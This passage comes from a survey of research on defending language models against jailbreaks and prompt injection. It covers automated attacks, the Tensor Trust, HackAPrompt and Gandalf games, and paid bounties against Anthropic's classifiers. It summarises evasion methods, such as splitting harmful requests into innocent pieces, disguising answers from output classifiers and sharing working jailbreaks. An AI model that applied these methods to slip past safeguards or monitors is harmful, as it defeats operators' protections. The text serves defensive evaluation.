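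Nasr and colleagues compare these failures to early adversarial training for image classifiers, which did not generalise when it used weak attacks or a fixed set of them. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when strong attacks were generated during training, and only within the space of attacks used there.

RPO doesn't quite fit this account, because it generated attacks during training and still failed. This may be because its attacks and its defence could change too little. RPO refreshed its attacks only once every 50 steps, on a model where those attacks seldom worked, and it could adjust only 20 tokens in response. PAT refreshed its attack in every round and held up better in its developers' test. But an image attack usually has to stay close to the original picture, while a jailbreak can be any text that fits in the input, so even training against strong attacks would cover a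 much smaller share of the possible attacks than it does for images.

### Does a large budget exaggerate the risk?

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of GPUs can beat it in a day, which is the normal standard in computer security. One objection is that most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot don't have a cluster of GPUs. A defence that fails this standard can still prevent some attacks, and an operator may reasonably want to know how many it prevents in practice.

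The objection partly holds for RPO. GCG needs the model's weights and hundreds of thousands of evaluations per request. The reinforcement-learning attack made at least 160 attempts per request, trained its own attacker model and used the target's output probabilities, which a chat user never sees. So the 98% and 96% figures don't measure what an ordinary user could do. The closest evidence on ordinary users is the adaptive PAIR test by Zhou and colleagues, which sent up to 90 prompts per request and succeeded 20% of the time on Vicuna and never on Llama-2. The Vicuna result is more informative, because PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests on Llama-2 even without the suffix.

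The objection fails for DPP on Mistral, because 25 prompts and a second language model were enough to beat DPP more than 80% of the time. It also fails for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on most of the models tested. The search was allowed 800 queries, but half of its successes on Gemini took 14 or fewer, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

Operators can make repeated queries harder to make by suspending accounts. If a service suspended an account after 20 suspicious messages, more than half of the successful searches on Gemini with Spotlighting would finish on a single account. On GPT-5 Mini, the median successful search would need four accounts, and in 53% of cases the attack would fail even after all 800 queries. Here, combining a more resistant model, a prompt-level defence and monitoring could prevent many attacks, even though each is imperfect.

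However, monitoring does nothing against an attacker who works on his own copy of the system. If the operator uses an open model with a published suffix, the attacker can run the search on his own computer, and the service receives only the finished prompt. One person can also run the search and share the result with others. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of the effort these attackers need. The operator would need to know how much computing the search takes and how often the resulting prompts work on other requests.

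## Evidence from human contests and deployed systems

People attacking a prompt make far fewer attempts than a search program, but they can work out why an attempt failed and copy ideas from each other. Three public games recorded thousands of people doing this. In all three, players tried to obtain a harmless phrase or a password, which models have no general training to withhold. The games therefore show how well prompt text alone enforces a rule. Defending against jailbreaks with a prompt is easier, because the prompt can build on refusals the model has already learned.

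### Tensor Trust

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game in which a language model guards each player's imaginary bank account. The owner writes an opening text, a closing text and a secret access code. The model must answer "access granted" to anyone who enters the code and to nobody else, so owners can't win with a prompt that refuses everything. The game places an attacker's message between the two texts, the same layout as Self-Reminder. The attacker can't see these texts, and a successful attack takes part of the owner's balance.

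The first data release contained 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences. Owners arrived at many of the techniques researchers use, including warnings about untrusted input, markers around the user's text, repeated instructions and worked examples. Toyer and colleagues also tried labelling different parts of the input as system and user messages. This made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the label alone gave the defensive text little extra weight on that model.

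Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed the complete records up to February 2024. Of 415,644 attacks on other players' accounts, 7.9% succeeded, but each attacked account faced 94 attacks on average. Attackers made the model grant access without the code on at least 3,316 of the 4,415 attacked accounts, or 75%.

The game showed owners the full text and result of every attack against them, so that they could repair their defences. They could also use the attacks on someone else. Chen and colleagues measured how often players did so within a week:

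| What happened when the player received the attack | Share reused against others |
|---|---|
| It succeeded | 10.0% |
| It revealed the access code | 7.4% |
| The model began with "access granted" but added more words, so it failed | 1.0% |
| It failed in another way | 0.72% |
| The player never received it, but similar players did | 0.03% |

Players copied attacks that had worked. Of the attacks Chen and colleagues traced, 8.9% used a text that the attacker had received before first using it, but these attacks made up 23.2% of the successful hijacks. They succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to submit. A defence therefore has to withstand the best attacks in circulation, even when most of the people using them could not have written them.

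Owners also learned from being attacked. In 78% of the cases where an owner came back within a week of a breach, he put a changed defence in place in that time. To see whether the changes helped, Chen and colleagues compared later attacks on the repaired account with the same kind of attack on other accounts over the same period. They counted attacks as the same kind if the texts shared enough short runs of characters, on a scale from 0 to 1:

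| Later attacks counted | Fall in success rate relative to other accounts |
|---|---|
| Exactly the same text | 47 points |
| Similarity of at least 0.8 | 38 points |
| Similarity of at least 0.6 | 25 points |
| Similarity of at least 0.5 | 17 points |

The repairs worked best against the attack that had prompted them, and less well the more a later attack differed from it. This is overfitting by people instead of an optimiser. The four estimates rest on different sets of 126 to 203 breaches, so it is uncertain exactly how quickly effectiveness declined as attacks changed. Repairs often failed even against the identical attack text. Pooled over all cases, that text succeeded 86% of the time before the repair and 36% after it, although the owner could read it while writing the new defence.

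Toyer and colleagues also tried attacks from the game on commercial chatbots and writing tools. They asked three chatbots for a joke that each normally refused to make. One of the three attacks they tested worked reliably on every chatbot, while the other two did no better than irrelevant text. When they looked for applications to test prompt injection on, a simple attack could usually override the system prompt. They did this work in 2023, and the applications have changed since.

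### HackAPrompt

Unlike Tensor Trust, where amateurs wrote the defences, HackAPrompt used defences written by its organisers, who based them on prompts from real applications and believed them to be robust. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) reports that more than 2,800 people submitted over 600,000 prompts for a share of $37,500 in prizes. Each of the ten challenges gave a model a task, such as translation, and participants had to make it produce a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. They solved nine of the ten within a few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis and so did not rely on its prompt alone.

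Participants could test prompts in a practice area and see the model's answers immediately. There, 7.7% of attempts succeeded, about the same rate as in Tensor Trust. Partial successes were especially useful. One team got ChatGPT to produce the phrase, but the attempt didn't count because the model kept writing afterwards. The team then found a way to cut the answer short, and leaderboard scores rose considerably. The emoji challenge attracted fewer attempts, and Schulhoff and colleagues suspect that people gave up because they couldn't make gradual progress. The automated attack on Data Sentinel also couldn't make gradual progress until it found its first partial success.

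The contest run by Schulhoff and colleagues supports the claim that, among thousands of people, someone will quickly get past a fixed prompt on a 2023 model. That is narrower than their conclusion that prompt-based defences "do not" work. The contest had no matching challenges without the defensive wording, so we can't tell from it how many attempts the wording stopped.

### Gandalf

Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera, comes closer to a controlled experiment. The model's system prompt contains a password, and the player has to extract it. For *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) ran a version for five weeks in late 2024 that assigned players at random to one of three OpenAI models and one of three applications: a general chatbot, a summariser or a chatbot limited to certain topics. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. The levels combined two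 defensive prompts with two filters:

| Level | Defensive prompt | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None |
| B | Short | None |
| C1 | Short | A filter for certain words in the message or answer |
| C2 | Short | A second model call that judges the exchange |
| C3 | Long | None |
| D | Long | Both filters |

Players took the C levels in random order and had to pass all three to reach D, so everyone who attempted D had already beaten the long prompt alone and each filter with the short prompt. Only 2.9% of them beat D on the general chatbot, 6.3% on the summariser and 6.4% on the topic chatbot. The game counts a player who stops as a failure, so some of the others may simply have lost interest. Still, the drop is so large that combining the layers probably made extraction much harder.

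The filters clearly improved on the long prompt alone, but the experiment can't show how much the long prompt contributed, because no level combined both filters with the short prompt or with no defensive prompt. Pfister and colleagues later sent a sample of attacks to all three C levels and found that each level blocked some that the others missed. This doesn't isolate the prompt's contribution either, since all three levels include a defensive prompt. The researchers also warn against ranking the types of defence by these results, because they put more work into the long prompt than into the model-based filter.

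The narrower applications were harder to attack overall. With GPT-4o-mini, players solved an average of 1.5 levels on the general chatbot, 1.0 on the summariser and 1.1 on the topic chatbot. The higher pass rates at level D on the narrow applications don't necessarily contradict this, because fewer and probably better players got that far. An operator can get this added protection by limiting the model's task with an ordinary instruction, provided users don't need the model for anything else.

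### People against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching

Nasr and colleagues ran automated attacks and also held a contest with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. Competitors wrote prompt injections for AgentDojo. The organisers disguised the names of the models and didn't tell competitors that a defence might be present. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

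These totals depend on how many people tried and how often, so the share of submissions that succeeded is more informative. The contest ran each scenario with and without the defence, which gives these rates in per cent:

| Model | Spotlighting: without → with | Prompt Sandwiching: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Flash | 28.8 → 43.7 | 4.4 → 3.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 Flash with reasoning | 10.7 → 21.4 | 5.3 → 12.0 |
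| Command A Reasoning | 20.5 → 32.8 | 4.3 → 6.5 |
| Grok 4 | 10.9 → 2.7 | 14.3 → 7.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low reasoning | 0.5 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium reasoning | 0.2 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.2 |

The success rate was higher with the defence in seven of the twelve comparisons and lower in four. Participants chose which challenges to attempt and how often, and could reuse text that had solved the undefended version on the defended one, so these results don't show that the defences helped attackers. But a strong protective effect should have shown up more consistently. The choice of model mattered far more than the defence. On GPT-5 Mini, fewer than one submission in a hundred succeeded, with or without a defence.

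Nasr and colleagues had results from both people and the automated search for 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. However, this compares several hundred people with a single run of the search. If each of 300 people independently had only a 1% chance of breaking a defence, at least one of them would succeed about 95% of the time.

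The success rate that matters depends on whether attackers share what they find. On a public chatbot, one person can post a working prompt for everyone else, and the Tensor Trust records show how readily people reuse such prompts, so the group's rate is the relevant one. For an internal tool with a few dozen users, the individual rate is a better measure of the risk. Three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, about two combinations more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People also spent different amounts of effort on different combinations, so the contest doesn't establish that a skilled individual beats the search.

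### Classifiers under paid attack

AI companies protect their most sensitive material with more than a prompt. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) have the longest record of paid attacks of any defence. One classifier checks the user's message, and another checks the model's answer as it is written and stops it if it becomes harmful. Anthropic trains both on examples generated by a language model from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

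Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that used classifiers to block jailbreaks, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version, which participants had not attacked in this contest. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In an automated test on jailbreaks kept out of its training, the new system refused over 95% of attempts. Without the classifiers, the model's own trained refusals stopped only 14%.

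Later attackers did find universal jailbreaks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain that some split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, while others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question. The new designs judge the answer together with the question. Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as high-risk if it answers more than five of eight test questions at half the detail of an unprotected model or better:

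| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that sees the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production version first uses a probe, a very cheap classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on it. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of the four, but the sample is small. At the oldest system's rate, one would expect 1.1 jailbreaks that answer all eight questions in 198,000 attempts. Treating the attempts as independent, the chance of finding none would be

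$$e^{-1.14} \approx 0.32$$

So the old system would also have gone unbroken in about a third of tests this size. Together, the three newer systems had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. This result supports judging the answer in context, the change all three share, more strongly than it supports the production version in particular.

Bounty results also don't show the upper limit of what attackers can do. No one in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside it found one using automated tools and substantial effort.

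Even a successful jailbreak can give the attacker less than an unprotected model would. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that break up the request and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without an attack, but only 32% and 49% under the two attacks. An attack success rate that counts every harmful answer equally does not reflect this loss of quality.

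The production version ran in the background on a month of real traffic, without affecting users, and would have refused 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but their rebuilt version of the old system refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of the improvement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages. A fast classifier screens for dangerous topics such as biology, and a second classifier, which needs more compute, examines the exchanges that the first one flags.

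### Defensive prompts as one layer of several

A defensive prompt is most useful against people who try only once or twice, or who paste in someone else's old jailbreak. The contests give little reason to rely on it against persistent attackers. For an operator who already has filters, its value depends on whether it stops attacks the filters miss, which cannot be determined from Gandalf.

Defensive prompts are also hard to combine with account monitoring. A filter records each block, so an operator can suspend a user after several. Pfister and colleagues applied this rule retrospectively to Gandalf sessions and found that ending a session after the combined defence had blocked three prompts would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past every individual defence. Players who knew about the rule might have been more careful or started a new session. A defensive prompt only changes the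 answer and leaves no such record, so Pfister and colleagues needed a separate classifier to identify refusals.

Defences can also make a system less useful to ordinary users without refusing their requests. With Gandalf's long prompt, models gave noticeably shorter answers with different content even when they didn't refuse, and the short prompt had a smaller effect of the same kind. An operator who counts only blocked requests would miss this. Pfister and colleagues also found that the rate of wrongly blocked requests depended heavily on the test set, since many defences that rarely blocked general questions blocked a much larger share of 60 harmless requests written to look suspicious.

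Defensive prompts have lost some of their advantage in compute, at least for companies that run their own models. The production version of Anthropic's classifiers uses 3.5% as much compute as the previous system. If that system still added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1%. Operators who rent a model can't build the probe that makes this saving possible, so adding a few dozen words to the prompt may still be by far their cheapest option.

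Speed is a clearer advantage. An operator can replace a prompt in minutes, whereas changing a classifier's behaviour requires another training run and new training data, although Anthropic can generate the data from revised rules. Among Tensor Trust breaches where the owner returned that week, 32% were followed by a new working defence within an hour. The repairs helped most against exact copies of the attack, so a quick change to the prompt is a reasonable first response when one particular jailbreak is spreading. It gives the operator some time to fix the weakness elsewhere, but reworded versions are likely to get through.

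### What outsiders cannot measure

An outsider can't tell which layer of a commercial chatbot caused a refusal. Extracting the system prompt would reveal any defensive wording in it, but not how many more attacks would succeed without that wording. Only the company, or an operator testing his own application, can measure that, by running the same adaptive attacks with and without the wording while keeping every other layer in place.

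Cunningham and colleagues say that the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the research group FAR.AI attacked various versions of Anthropic's system, but the jailbreak counts above come from Anthropic's own bounty programme. The 0.05% refusal rate on real traffic includes both correct and mistaken refusals, and it doesn't include harmful answers that the classifiers missed.
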